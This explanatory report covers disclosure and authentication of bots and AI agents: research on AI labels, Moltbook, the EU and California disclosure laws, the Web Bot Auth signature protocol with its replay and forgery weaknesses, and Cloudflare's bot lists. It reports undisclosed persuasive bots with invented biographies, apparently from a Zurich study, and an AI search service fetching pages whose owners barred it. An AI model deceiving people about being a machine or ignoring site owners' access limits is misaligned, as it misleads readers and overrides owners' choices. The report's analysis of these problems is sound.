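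The company also set 13 November 2026 as the last day for RSS feeds, which let people follow a subreddit in a news-reading app. It blamed large-scale scraping and automated abuse, but the change also affected developers and moderators who weren't hiding bots. *Reddit to Remove RSS* (Tsai, 2026) collects complaints from developers, including Jeff Johnson, who asked why Reddit hadn't simply imposed stricter limits on the feeds. He said he would leave the site and close the subreddit where he supports his software's users. Moderators were also worried, since some use the feeds to monitor their communities.

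### What labels do to readers

A label can't affect people who don't notice it. The best evidence comes from advertising. In *Going Native*, Wojdynski and Evans (2016) showed 242 people a news page containing a paid article with a disclosure, and fewer than one in ten recognised the article as advertising. Disclosures worked better in the middle or at the bottom of the article than at the top, and better when they used plain words such as "advertising". A bot label is shorter than most of those disclosures, so its position and wording probably matter at least as much.

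People who notice an AI label tend to trust the content slightly less. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) ran two experiments with 4,976 participants in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a human or an AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labelling a headline "false". Participants seemed to assume that an AI had done the whole job, which suggests that a vague label can make honest work look worse than it is.

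Lower trust doesn't necessarily make people harder to persuade. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told one group that an expert AI model had written it, told another that a human policy expert had, and told a third nothing about the author. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels didn't significantly affect how much people changed their minds.

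In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) studied more than 6,200 customers of a financial company who received sales calls from either a human or a chatbot. Chatbots that didn't identify themselves as chatbots sold as well as skilled staff and four times as well as inexperienced staff. When the chatbot said at the start that it was a chatbot, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. Customers bought less because they thought the disclosed chatbot knew less and had less empathy, although it was the same software.

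These results are compatible, because someone can judge an argument about college sports without caring who wrote it, while someone on the phone can hang up as soon as they learn that the caller is a machine. Both situations arise with bots on forums. A label will probably do little to weaken a well-written political argument, but it may greatly reduce the influence of an account whose appeal depends on a personal story, like those the Zurich researchers invented. Gallegos and colleagues tested single messages with no such story, and they called the AI an "expert" model, which may have made the label less off-putting.

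Readers can also draw the wrong conclusion from a missing label. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, found that when some false headlines carried warnings, people judged the false headlines without warnings to be more accurate than they did when no headlines carried warnings. If the same thing happens with accounts, putting an "App" label on declared bots could make undeclared bots look slightly more human.

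### Moltbook: people posing as agents

Moltbook had the reverse problem. Matt Schlicht launched it in January 2026 as a Reddit-like forum where people could read but only AI agents were supposed to post. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, the program behind TomWikiAssist. An agent signed itself up and sent its owner a link, and the owner claimed the agent by posting a code on X. This tied the agent to an X account but didn't show that an AI had written the posts.

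Within days, posts in which agents seemed to found religions or plot against humanity spread widely. The security firm Wiz then found that the site had left its database open. The database listed about 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, or about 88 agents each. One person could register agents in bulk with a simple script, and a human could post by sending the site the same kind of request an agent would. The open database also exposed the agents' access keys, so an outsider could post as someone else's agent.

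Ning Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, used the timing of posts to distinguish agents acting alone from agents directed by their owners. OpenClaw wakes an agent at regular intervals, so an agent left alone posts at a fairly steady rhythm, which becomes irregular when its owner steps in with instructions. Li traced six of the most famous episodes on Moltbook and found that none clearly began with an agent acting alone. Three began with accounts whose irregular timing pointed to human involvement. Timing is indirect evidence, since an owner could write the agent's instructions in advance and let it post on schedule.

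Proving that a poster is software is harder than proving that it is a person, because a person can always use software to pass the test. A puzzle that only a machine could solve quickly would stop someone typing by hand, but not someone who has a chatbot solve it and then posts their own text. On Moltbook, the false label mostly misled people about what AI systems do when left alone. On a site that gives labelled bots privileges, such as faster posting, a false label could also let people get around the limits on human accounts.

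### What the law requires

In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI by the time the interaction begins. No notice is necessary if this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The Act defines a provider as whoever develops an AI system and puts it on the market under their own name. The provider of Ana's travel assistant would be the start-up, even though a laboratory trained the model.

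Article 50 also requires providers to put machine-readable marks in AI-generated text, images, sound and video. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed that systems already on the market before August would have until 2 December 2026 to comply with this requirement. Those who use AI to publish text informing the public on matters of public interest must also disclose that they used AI, unless a human has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Breaches of Article 50 can bring fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

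The Act exempts many free and open-source systems from its other duties but not from Article 50, so having public code does not by itself exempt a program like OpenClaw from that article. The Act does exempt people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes from the duties it places on users. A hobbyist whose agent posts under a human-sounding name may therefore have no duty to disclose this, even if the software's maker does.

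California's law is older and narrower. The version passed in 2018, which took effect in July 2019, prohibited using a bot to mislead people in California about its artificial identity to sell them something or influence their vote in an election. It applied only if the operator intended to deceive, and a clear and conspicuous disclosure was a complete defence. The law covered only accounts on sites with at least ten million monthly visitors from the United States, and it put no duty on the platforms. Using a bot to post fake hotel reviews and win bookings would be a typical violation. The Zurich accounts would probably have been legal, since they weren't used to sell anything and no election was involved.

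AB 410, a bill introduced in 2025, proposed to widen the law by requiring bots to disclose that they are bots at first contact, whatever the operator's purpose. A separate California law, SB 243, has applied since January 2026 to companion chatbots, which are designed for social relationships. Their operators must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human.

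The European and Californian rules place the duty to disclose automation on those who make or run the software, and don't require platforms to label accounts. A regulator can't easily enforce that duty against someone it can't identify.

### Do labels burden only honest operators?

A common objection is that spammers will not declare their bots, so labels will appear mainly on accounts that were not a concern. Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) describes brands that plant disguised advertising on Reddit in the hope that chatbots such as ChatGPT will repeat it, and a label would ruin the disguise. In the experiment by Luo and colleagues, a chatbot's sales fell by about four-fifths when it disclosed that it was a chatbot, which suggests how much operators could lose by declaring. Meanwhile, honest operators have to fill in forms and, on Reddit,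 may also have to rewrite their bots.

The reply is that compulsory labels let a platform act against an unlabelled account as soon as it has good evidence of automation, without having to show that any particular post did harm. The Zurich accounts, for example, wrote relevant and apparently polite arguments, so their content gave moderators little reason to remove them, and their invented biographies were impossible to check. Compulsory labels also prevent operators from claiming they didn't know that disclosure was expected.

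Labels can also help the operators who use them. The software company AltLayer's *Twitter/X login troubleshooting guide* advises people running agents on X to turn on the "Automated" label so that X is less likely to flag the account as inauthentic. That advice makes sense only because X looks for undeclared automation and acts on it. The guide also tells them to turn off two-factor authentication because the agent software can't handle this extra security step at login, but doing so makes the account easier to steal.

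The reply depends on detecting unlabelled bots, which leaves much of the objection standing. Reddit's 100,000 removals a day include only the bots it caught. PPC Land reports that in January 2025 moderators found bot farms using a new privacy setting to hide their posting histories, which are among the few things an ordinary reader can check. A careful operator whose account posts slowly and writes well is unlikely to be caught and gains a lot by staying unlabelled, though the risk is much higher for an operator running thousands of accounts that post hastily.

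Platforms can at least limit the burden on operators who disclose that their accounts are automated. On Mastodon, an operator labels a bot by ticking a box, which takes seconds and leaves the bot working as before. Reddit first asked bot operators to register for a label, then told them six months later that their access would end unless they moved to Reddit's platform or signed an agreement. Operators who saw this happen have less reason to disclose their bots the next time a platform asks.

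## Signed web requests

Operators who declare their software can lose access to ordinary websites too. In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) visited the 10,000 most popular websites with the same software, changing only its user-agent string. When the string named ChatGPT-User, OpenAI's page-fetching bot, 21% of sites refused a visit they would have allowed from Chrome, and another 5% served a different page. Only 5.7% refused when the string named an unknown bot.

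Those sites had some reason to be suspicious, since anyone can copy the name ChatGPT-User, as happened here. The researchers also requested a sample of pages through Anthropic's real Claude fetcher, which uses addresses that Anthropic publishes. It received 77% of the pages that their imitation of it had been denied. Most of the sites that had refused the imitation, or the companies that filter their traffic, were apparently willing to serve the agent once they could tell it was genuine.

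Web Bot Auth is a draft protocol in which the operator's software signs its web requests and the site checks the signature, which is more reliable than checking a name or an address. Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare and Sandor Major of Google are writing the protocol for the IETF, and *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) is the latest version. It builds on HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421), a finished IETF standard for signing chosen parts of a web request. An early draft of that standard, *Signing HTTP Messages* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2020), allowed for servers that change parts of a request while relaying it. Such changes would invalidate a signature over the whole request.

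### How signing works

Suppose the travel start-up wants the hotel's site to recognise its agent.

1. The start-up generates a pair of keys and keeps the secret one on the servers that run the agent.
2. It publishes the public key in a directory, a small file at a fixed path on its own domain (/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory). The file can list several keys, with the dates between which each is valid.
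3. When the agent requests a page, its software chooses which parts of the request to sign, adds a creation time and an expiry time, and makes the signature. It attaches the result in three headers, which are lines of information that travel with a request.
4. The hotel's server reads the start-up's domain from the headers and fetches the directory over an encrypted connection, unless it already has a recent copy.
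5. The server picks out the right key and checks that the signature fits the request and hasn't expired. The hotel then decides what to do with the visitor.

The hotel and the start-up need no earlier contact. This is the main advantage of signed requests over passwords and shared access keys, which an operator would have to arrange with every site its agent might visit.

Fetching the directory creates a new risk because the hotel's server visits an address supplied by a stranger. A malicious visitor could supply the address of a machine inside the hotel's network, or of a file that never finishes downloading. Meunier and Major advise sites to refuse private addresses and limit the size and duration of each fetch, and they forbid following redirects automatically.

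### A signed request from Ana's assistant

At noon UTC on 1 December 2026, Ana's assistant searches the hotel's site for a room. The start-up's domain is travel.example and the hotel's is hotel.example. The request could look like this, with invented values, a shortened signature and one long line broken up:

```
GET /rooms?nights=2&max=300 HTTP/1.1
Host: hotel.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://travel.example"
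Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1796126400;expires=1796126460;
    keyid="k7Qd2VxR9mTzB4hLw0sYpNfE3uJcA8gXoI5iK1rWb6M";
    tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:mX4tq1Rz...Zk7CCw==:
```

The Signature-Agent header gives the domain where the hotel can find the start-up's keys.

The Signature-Input header lists what the signature covers, then gives details about the signature. Here the signature covers "@authority", which is the domain of the site receiving the request, and the Signature-Agent header. The created and expires times, given in seconds since the start of 1970, make this signature valid for one minute. The keyid is a fingerprint of the public key, and the hotel uses it to find the right key in the directory. The tag marks this as a Web Bot Auth signature, since other systems use the same standard for other purposes.

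The Signature header contains the signature. With Ed25519, a common signing algorithm, it is 88 characters long. A request can carry more than one signature, so the label "sig1" ties the three headers together.

The start-up's software doesn't sign the request as a whole. It writes out a short text and signs that:

```
"@authority": hotel.example
"signature-agent";key="sig1": "https://travel.example"
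"@signature-params": (everything after "sig1=" in Signature-Input)
```

The hotel's server rebuilds this text from the request it received and checks the signature against it. If a single character differs, the check fails. The text doesn't include the page Ana's assistant asked for, the number of nights or the price limit, so changing any of those doesn't affect the check.

### Replaying and altering the request

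Encryption hides the request from eavesdroppers on the network, but every server that handles it can read it. A thief could copy it from a badly protected log at the hotel. The table shows what happens when the thief uses the copy, both with the signature above and with one that also covers the method (whether the request fetches a page or submits something), the full address and the body (the content of a submitted form).

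| What the thief does | Signature above | Signature that covers more |
|---|---|---|
| Sends the copy to another hotel's site | Signature check fails, because the domain differs | Signature check fails |
| Sends it to the same hotel two minutes later | Expiry check fails | Expiry check fails |
| Writes in a later expiry time first | Signature check fails, because the signed text differs | Signature check fails |
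| Sends it unchanged to the same hotel within the minute | Passes | Passes, unless the hotel looks for repeats |
| Turns it into a booking for forty rooms within the minute | Passes | Signature check fails |

The forty-room booking is the worrying case. The draft requires a signature to cover only the Signature-Agent header and either the site's domain or the full address. If the signature covers the domain but not the full address, the thief can attach it to any request to that site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that operators who want to limit this reuse also sign the method and the path.

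To protect the body, the start-up's software has to add a header called Content-Digest, which contains a fingerprint of the body, and sign that header too. The hotel then has to compare the fingerprint with the body it received. Meunier and Major left this optional because most automated traffic only fetches pages, and software would have to hold each body in memory to calculate its fingerprint before sending the body. That is reasonable for a crawler, but an agent that makes bookings has much more reason to sign what it submits.

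How long a signature stays valid also matters. The draft recommends a maximum of 24 hours, which is long enough for a thief to do a lot with a stolen signature. It also warns operators against reusing one signature for many requests, since anyone who sees such a signature can use it like a password for that one site until it expires.

The hotel can catch an exact copy only if the start-up includes a nonce, a random value that it uses only once. The hotel must store every nonce until its signature expires, and share the list across servers if the site runs on more than one. The draft doesn't require this. According to *The Bot Authentication Protocol Explained*, a developer's guide, Cloudflare doesn't check nonces and instead recommends an expiry of about one minute. An exact copy sent before the signature expires would therefore probably pass Cloudflare's signature check.

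The hotel can refuse a request and ask the start-up for a new signature that covers more of the request and includes a nonce. It might accept the minimum from agents that only look at rooms and require more at the booking form.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with a secret key matching the directory at travel.example signed those parts of the request. Because the directory's path is reserved for whoever runs the domain, the hotel can connect the request to that domain. It can then count, limit or block the domain's visits, much as it might with an IP address. The start-up keeps its reputation if it moves to new servers.

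The hotel may still not know who runs the domain. For example, Cloudflare lists a key directory at a cfdata.org address for its Agent Readiness scanner, which tests how well websites work for AI agents. A site owner who saw only that address might not recognize it as Cloudflare's and would have to look it up elsewhere, perhaps in a registry or on an "agent card", a proposed file in which a signer describes itself.

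The signature also doesn't show that the operator is honest. A spammer can buy a domain, publish a key and sign every request correctly. If sites block the domain, the spammer can buy another. Meunier and Major acknowledge that their protocol doesn't try to prevent this. They designed it for honest operators who want sites to recognise them.

Ana's consent is also missing. The draft doesn't cover authorization or delegation, and the working group's charter excludes authenticating the person behind an agent.

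The hotel can't tell from the signature which of the start-up's agents made the request, either. The draft advises operators to use separate keys and directories for agents they want sites to tell apart, but two copies of the same assistant, one working for Ana and one for an abusive customer, would normally sign with the same key. The start-up could identify the responsible customer only if it kept records.

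The signer might not be an AI agent. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary script can use an authenticated agent identity, just as a bot can log in with a person's password. This hardly matters for most sites, since the same operator is answerable either way. It would have mattered on Moltbook, where the question was whether an AI had written the posts.

How much a signature can help settle a dispute depends on what it covers. If the start-up denies having ordered forty rooms, the hotel can produce the signed request from its log. The minimum signature shows only that the start-up's software signed some request to the hotel at about that time, so the start-up could reply that somebody copied the signature and changed the order. If the signature also covers the request body, the start-up would instead have to argue that a thief had its key or that the agent had acted against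 its instructions.

### Stolen and copied keys

If someone steals the start-up's secret key, the start-up should publish a new public key and delete the old one from its directory. Its domain stays the same, so sites that already trust the start-up can continue to do so.

Deleting the key doesn't take effect at once, because sites save copies of the directory to avoid fetching it for every request. The sample directory in the draft allows them to keep a copy for a day. Until a site fetches the new version, it will accept the thief's signatures, and the start-up can't make it fetch sooner. Meunier and Major acknowledge that their protocol has no true revocation. They describe short signature lifetimes as the only faster remedy, but these mainly help when somebody has copied a signature, because a thief who has the key can keep making new ones.

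The start-up also can't solve the problem by taking its directory offline. The draft tells sites to keep their saved keys when they can't reach a directory, since otherwise a brief outage would make every site stop recognising the operator. The start-up has to keep the directory running and serve a version without the stolen key.

At a working group meeting in November 2025, Jonathan Hoyland warned that anyone can host someone else's public key at their own web address, according to the IETF (2025) minutes. Copying a public key doesn't let anyone sign with it, but it could make a false link between two parties look real. The draft therefore recommends that an operator sign the directory with every key it lists, which someone who had only copied the keys couldn't do. It doesn't require this of directories that sites fetch directly.

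A scammer can also fool a careless site with their own key. The scammer publishes the key at scam.example and visits the hotel once, so that the hotel's server saves it. The scammer then sends a second request that names travel.example in the Signature-Agent header but is signed with the scammer's key. If the hotel's server looks up keys by fingerprint alone, it will find the saved key, accept the signature and attribute the request to the start-up. The start-up would never find out, because nobody contacted its directory. To prevent this, the draft requires sites to look up each key by both its fingerprint and the address where it was published.

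### Proxies and rented browsers

Many sites receive their traffic through a reverse proxy, a server that passes requests on to the site, as Cloudflare's filtering does. If the proxy changes the domain, the path or a signed header before forwarding a request, the hotel's own check will fail even without an attack. Some proxies also reorder the search terms in an address so that they can reuse saved pages, which breaks a signature over the full address. An operator can avoid the reordering problem by signing the individual search terms instead.

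The hotel can also let the proxy check signatures and report the results. This saves the hotel work and avoids the problem of altered requests, though it adds to fears that a few large companies will become gatekeepers. The hotel never has to see a key, but it has to trust the proxy's results.

The draft distinguishes between a signature that fails and one that the site can't check, for example because the operator's directory is down. A signature may fail because it was forged or because a proxy mishandled the request. A signature that can't be checked gives the site very little information, and Meunier and Major advise sites to treat such a request much as they would have before the protocol existed.

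An agent may also work through a browser that its operator rents from another company. In an example in the draft, the agent signs its request and the rented browser adds a second signature that covers the first. The site can check both signatures to confirm that the browser forwarded a request the agent had signed. It can't tell whether the agent had authorised the browser to act for it.

If only the browser company signs, the site learns even less about who is responsible. Cloudflare runs a rented browser of this kind, called Browser Rendering, and a URL scanner built on it. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* explains that the scanner qualifies for the company's list of verified bots because a known owner directs its traffic, but that Browser Rendering by itself doesn't. A rented browser's signature identifies the company that provides the browser, which may know who was using it.

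### Agents in a user's own browser

Signing is hardest for agents that run on the user's own computer. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) tested six web agents in January and February 2026. Those that ran locally, including OpenClaw and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, connected from the user's own internet address. Claude for Chrome also ran as an extension inside the user's ordinary browser.

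Suppose the start-up offers Ana a browser extension. If the start-up puts its secret key in every copy, any customer with some technical skill can extract the key and sign requests as the start-up. If it gives each copy a different key, sites could use Ana's key to follow her around the web. Meunier and Major advise against keys tied to a particular person for this reason.

The start-up could instead keep the key on its own server and have each extension request a signature every time it needs one. The start-up would then probably learn which sites Ana's agent visits, and every visit would depend on its server. It would also have to decide whether to trust the software requesting the signature, since a customer could modify the extension to obtain signatures for web requests that the start-up's agent never made.

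Someone who runs OpenClaw at home is both the operator and the user, so they could publish a key on their own domain. This is technically easy for a hobbyist who already has a website, but the domain may reveal who they are, and most site owners will never have heard of it.

### Who signs and who checks

Few agents currently sign their requests. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 agents, found that only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent did. Six others looked like human visitors because they used browser names like Chrome's and home or local internet connections. Fayolle and colleagues likewise mention signature headers only for ChatGPT Agent.

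A few other services also sign their requests. In *Non-human traffic has overtaken human traffic*, Hulea (2026), an IT consultant, names ChatGPT Agent, Block's Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser as the first "signed agents" that Cloudflare recognised. Browserbase and Anchor Browser provide browsers for other people's agents, so their signatures may cover many agents, and it is again uncertain who directs each one.

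Support among companies that check signatures seems broader. Hulea lists Amazon's web firewall, Akamai, Vercel and Shopify in addition to Cloudflare, and reports that Visa and Mastercard use the protocol as a basis for agent payments. A site behind one of these services may be able to use signatures without writing any code, but it may not have turned the feature on, or may not treat signed visitors any better.

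There doesn't seem to be a published figure for the share of agent traffic that is signed. Hulea refers only to a "small initial cohort". Weiss and colleagues call verifiable self-identification by bots fundamental to a sustainable web, but they don't give a figure either, although Cloudflare is probably in the best position to produce one. It could count signed requests fairly easily, but counting all agent requests would be much harder because many agents look like people using a browser.

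While so few agents sign their requests, a site can't conclude much from a missing signature. The visitor could be a person, an honest agent whose operator hasn't started signing yet, or a scraper trying to hide. A hotel that turned away every unsigned agent it detected would lose most of its agent customers, including Ana if her start-up was slow to adopt the protocol.

Operators will have more reason to sign requests if signing gets their agents into more sites. Results from Chen and colleagues suggest that it might, since many sites that refused a fetcher with an unproven name accepted one with a proven name. But the fetcher in their test proved its identity by its address. They couldn't test signatures the same way, because an outsider can't sign as Anthropic or OpenAI.

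### The working group's timetable

The IETF set up the Web Bot Auth working group on 23 October 2025. According to the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, the group had until 30 April 2026 to send two specifications to the committee that approves standards, one for authenticating bots and one for conveying more information about them. It had until 31 August to send advice on running the system. It missed the April deadline, adopting the signature draft as an official working document only on 1 September. That version is the latest, and it expires on 5 March 2027 because every IETF draft lapses after six months unless it is updated.

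Part of the delay came from disagreement about the group's purpose. At the November 2025 meeting, Eric Rescorla, Martin Thomson and Brian Campbell objected to the drafts and asked the group to define the problem and the uses first. Campbell suggested mutual TLS as a method that takes less work. TLS is the encryption that protects ordinary web connections. In mutual TLS, the visitor proves its identity with a certificate when the connection opens, so it doesn't have to sign each request. But the proof applies only to that connection. If the hotel is behind a proxy, the agent's connection ends at the proxy, whereas a signature inside the request can be forwarded to the hotel.

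Rescorla later proposed a different approach with Richard Barnes of Cisco. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) describes a system that lets a site admit wanted bots and limit how often they visit without linking any request to a particular sender. This may be enough for a site that only wants to keep its servers from being overloaded. But the hotel with forty unwanted bookings needs to know whom to contact, and anonymity would make that harder to find out. The agenda for the group's July meeting gave the two proposals 40 minutes each (IETF, 2026).

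Operators who already sign requests may have to change their software as the draft develops. In earlier versions, for example, the Signature-Agent header contained a web address without a label such as "sig1". Some operators still use this form, which the current draft allows but does not require sites to accept.

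## Allowlists and who controls them

Once the hotel's server has checked the start-up's signature, the hotel can admit the agent, limit how fast it fetches pages, charge it for access, challenge it with a test meant to be hard for software, or block it. The hotel can also apply different rules to different pages.

Few site owners want to make this decision separately for hundreds of bots. Many leave it to the company that filters their traffic, which keeps a list of bots it has checked and gives its customers a few settings. Cloudflare's list has an unusually wide effect because more than 20% of web domains sit behind the company's servers, according to Lee and Becker's *Your site, your rules*.

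### How a bot gets onto Cloudflare's list

Cloudflare's *Verified bots* sets two conditions for joining the list. First, the bot must identify itself honestly and in a way that Cloudflare can check. It can use a Web Bot Auth signature, reverse DNS, or a published list of IP addresses with a stable user-agent string. Second, it must not abuse its access. It must obey robots.txt and keep its request rate reasonable, and Cloudflare must not have seen it attacking sites or evading their owners' wishes.

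In 2025 Cloudflare created a separate class of "signed agents" for software that acts on end users' instructions. It merged this class into its verified bots on 1 July 2026, and its directory now distinguishes the two with a field marked "direct" or "intermediary".

The second condition is awkward for agents like Ana's, since Google and OpenAI don't think robots.txt necessarily binds an agent that a person has sent. Cloudflare's published conditions make no exception for such agents, so a start-up that followed Google's example couldn't be sure its agent would stay on the list.

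Until August 2026, Cloudflare staff checked every application to its bot directory against an internal rubric. The number of new bots submitted each year has grown about sevenfold since 2023, and Laxman explains in *BotBase for Operators* that software now does the first checks. It looks for duplicates, checks that the user-agent string is specific enough to identify the bot, and tests the claimed identification method, for instance by validating a signature. A bot that passes every check can go straight into the directory, and staff review the rest.

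These checks test the first condition much better than the second. Software can confirm a signature in moments, but a new bot has little past behaviour to examine. Wikipedia's volunteers address this by watching a trial run, while Cloudflare relies mainly on removing bots that misbehave later.

Operators had complained that applying felt like a "black box". Laxman writes that they can now follow their applications in the dashboard and see why Cloudflare rejected one. In October, though, Cloudflare told rejected applicants in its documentation that the dashboard doesn't show the reason and that they should contact support.

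### What a place on the list is worth

Until July 2026, Cloudflare allowed verified bots by default on almost every site behind it, without the challenges it gives to suspicious visitors. Since then, it has let a verified bot in only if the site allows that bot's category. Unverified bots are still blocked by default.

Every Cloudflare customer can control the Search, Agent and Training categories. Search covers crawlers that index pages to answer questions later, Agent covers software acting for a person in real time, and Training covers crawlers that collect material for AI models. Cloudflare's *AI traffic options* (2026) lets the site owner allow each category, block it everywhere or block it only on pages that display ads.

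Cloudflare announced that from 15 September 2026 it would block Agent and Training bots by default on pages with ads on domains new to its service. Lee and Becker reason that an ad shows the owner wanted a person to see the page. Suppose Ana's assistant consults a small travel blog before it chooses a neighbourhood in Porto. If the blog joined after that date and its owner kept the default settings, the assistant could read only the pages without ads, even if it had a valid signature and was on the list.

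In a less obvious change from the same announcement, Cloudflare would apply the stricter of the owner's two settings to any crawler that collects pages for both search and training. A site that blocks Training would also block Googlebot and could disappear from Google's results, unless its owner had opted out. Suganthan calls this change a trap in *Cloudflare just changed the AI crawler defaults*. Cloudflare wants to push companies into running a separate crawler for each purpose, but site owners who don't read the announcement could lose visitors in the meantime.

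Owners can also charge. Cloudflare launched a marketplace called Pay-Per-Crawl in July 2025, in which crawlers pay for the pages they take.

A site that admits an intermediary also admits everyone who uses it. Cloudflare is experimenting with a `Forwarded` header, in which the intermediary names the party behind a request. If a request carried `Forwarded: for="openai"`, for example, the site could apply its rule for OpenAI. The site would still have to trust the intermediary to name the right party.

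### Edge Network and Wikimedia

Edge Network, another company that filters traffic, gives the site a score for how likely the visitor is to be human and, separately, the domain of any agent that has proved its identity. The sample code in Edge Network's *Verified AI Agents* sends verified agents to the site's API, admits other visitors who score at least 40 and blocks the rest. The site owner can also reject all verified agents. According to Edge Network's *Verified Agents*, software that shows clear signs of automation but doesn't declare itself gets a low score whatever the owner chooses, and the document presents this as the incentive to declare.

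The sample code treats every verified agent alike. Spammers can also sign requests correctly, so a cautious site would have to add its own list of trusted domains. Edge warns that Google signs its browsing agent's requests but not Googlebot's, so a site that required signatures from everyone would block Google's search crawler.

The Wikimedia Foundation sets its own rules for software that reads its sites, separate from the volunteers' rules for bots that edit. Petrillo and Müller, in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, report that bots account for 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive traffic. People tend to read popular pages, which Wikimedia caches in data centres around the world. Crawlers also visit obscure pages, which only the main data centres can supply.

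Wikimedia doesn't want to shut crawlers out, because its mission is to give away knowledge. It also can't easily single out the bad ones, so a measure against one crawler may affect all the others. It therefore plans to rely more on limits and fees than on blocking. It is setting up tiers of access with enforceable limits, steering heavy users from scraping to its APIs, and asking the heaviest to use the Wikimedia Enterprise service and help pay for the servers.

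### Do crawlers and agents obey robots.txt?

A site can also ask bots to stay away by listing them in its public robots.txt file, as Amazon does. In August 2025 Amazon added six AI crawlers to the file, including some from Meta, Google, Huawei and Mistral, according to Modern Retail's *Amazon quietly blocks AI bots from Meta, Google, Huawei and more* (2025). By November it had added ChatGPT-User and OpenAI's search crawler, according to EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises*.

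*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) reports the most direct test of whether bots obey such requests. Researchers put different robots.txt rules on servers they controlled, ranging from a request to slow down to a complete ban, and recorded what bots did under each. Under the complete ban, an obedient bot should fetch only robots.txt, so the researchers divided each bot's requests for robots.txt by all its requests. A bot that fetched the file once and then nine other pages would score 0.1, and a perfectly obedient one would score 1.

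Compliance fell as the rules became stricter. Search engine optimisation crawlers, which companies use to study how sites rank, complied most often. AI assistants and AI search crawlers complied almost as often, which surprised the researchers because many press reports had described AI bots ignoring the file. Individual bots differed widely, and their operators' promises were a poor predictor of compliance.

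The ranking covers only bots that gave a name, so it probably makes automated traffic as a whole look better behaved than it is. Scrapers that impersonate an AI company's bot distort the results in the other direction by making that company look less compliant than it is. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites earlier research that found moderate compliance among AI bots and attributed some violations to such impostors. It also cites a study in which the major AI crawlers generally respected the file.

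In a separate test, Cloudflare bought new domains, disallowed all bots in robots.txt, and asked Perplexity, an AI search company, about the domains. Perplexity's answers described what was on the pages. Cloudflare later took the company's crawler off its list.

Asking crawlers to slow down in robots.txt is likely to work on many of the well-known ones. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) mentions a small but growing number of sites that use the file to explicitly invite AI crawlers. The file is least dependable when a site owner wants to keep a bot out altogether. The owner then needs a tool that can refuse the bot's requests, often supplied by a company like Cloudflare.

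### The gatekeeper argument

Critics worry that these companies could end up deciding which agents work. If Ana's assistant isn't on Cloudflare's list, it may fail on many sites behind Cloudflare, and Ana will probably blame the assistant and switch to a better-known one.

Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* identifies the list as the problem, since anyone with a domain can sign requests, but a signature becomes widely useful only once the signer is on a "centralized and curated" list. To be listed, an operator has to apply, meet Cloudflare's policy and produce enough traffic, and its entry lapses if its traffic drops off. The article accepts this process as quality control for Cloudflare's customers but calls it gatekeeping for the rest of the web.

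In January 2025, Cloudflare's *Verified Bots Policy* required a bot to make more than 1,000 requests a day across several domains, partly so that it would show up in the company's samples. A hobbyist with one agent would never reach that volume. A new company could get stuck, because it needed traffic to be listed while sites were turning it away for not being listed. The current conditions don't mention a minimum, which is a substantial improvement. A small operator must still find out that the list exists and apply, and may have to do so again for each company that keeps one.

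The *Draft Charter* for the IETF's WebBotAuthN Working Group asked for particular attention to barriers facing new bots and new sites, and stated that the design "should not introduce any new ‘choke points’" around bots' identity. But it put the sharing of bots' reputations outside the group's scope. Even if the group keeps signatures open to everybody, private companies can still create a choke point by deciding whose signatures to accept.

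Cloudflare replies that it doesn't make the decision. Laxman writes that what to allow is "ultimately up to the individual site owner", and even customers on the free plan can change the new settings. The company has also made it easier to apply, and it eventually wants operators to be able to ask a site directly for admission.

The reply is right about who has the final say, but in practice many owners will never open the settings page, so Cloudflare's default will apply to their sites. Cloudflare also has business interests on several sides. It sells protection to sites, runs a marketplace where crawler operators pay, and rents out a platform on which thousands of customers run their own automations.

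Lee and Becker call the loss of trusted status across so many domains "a deterrent with teeth". This gives large operators a good reason to behave, but it also makes a wrongful rejection or removal very damaging. Lee and Becker concede that their system may not work beyond "the users who can afford to be identifiable", and suggest exploring private ways to limit traffic. Rescorla and Barnes share this aim in their proposal for anonymous bots.

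Site owners who don't want to depend on Cloudflare can check signatures themselves and keep their own lists. Amazon has the staff to do that, but Ana's hotel probably doesn't.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The premise of all these lists is that a site may choose its visitors. Perplexity disputes this when the visitor is an agent working for one of the site's customers. Its web browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop there.

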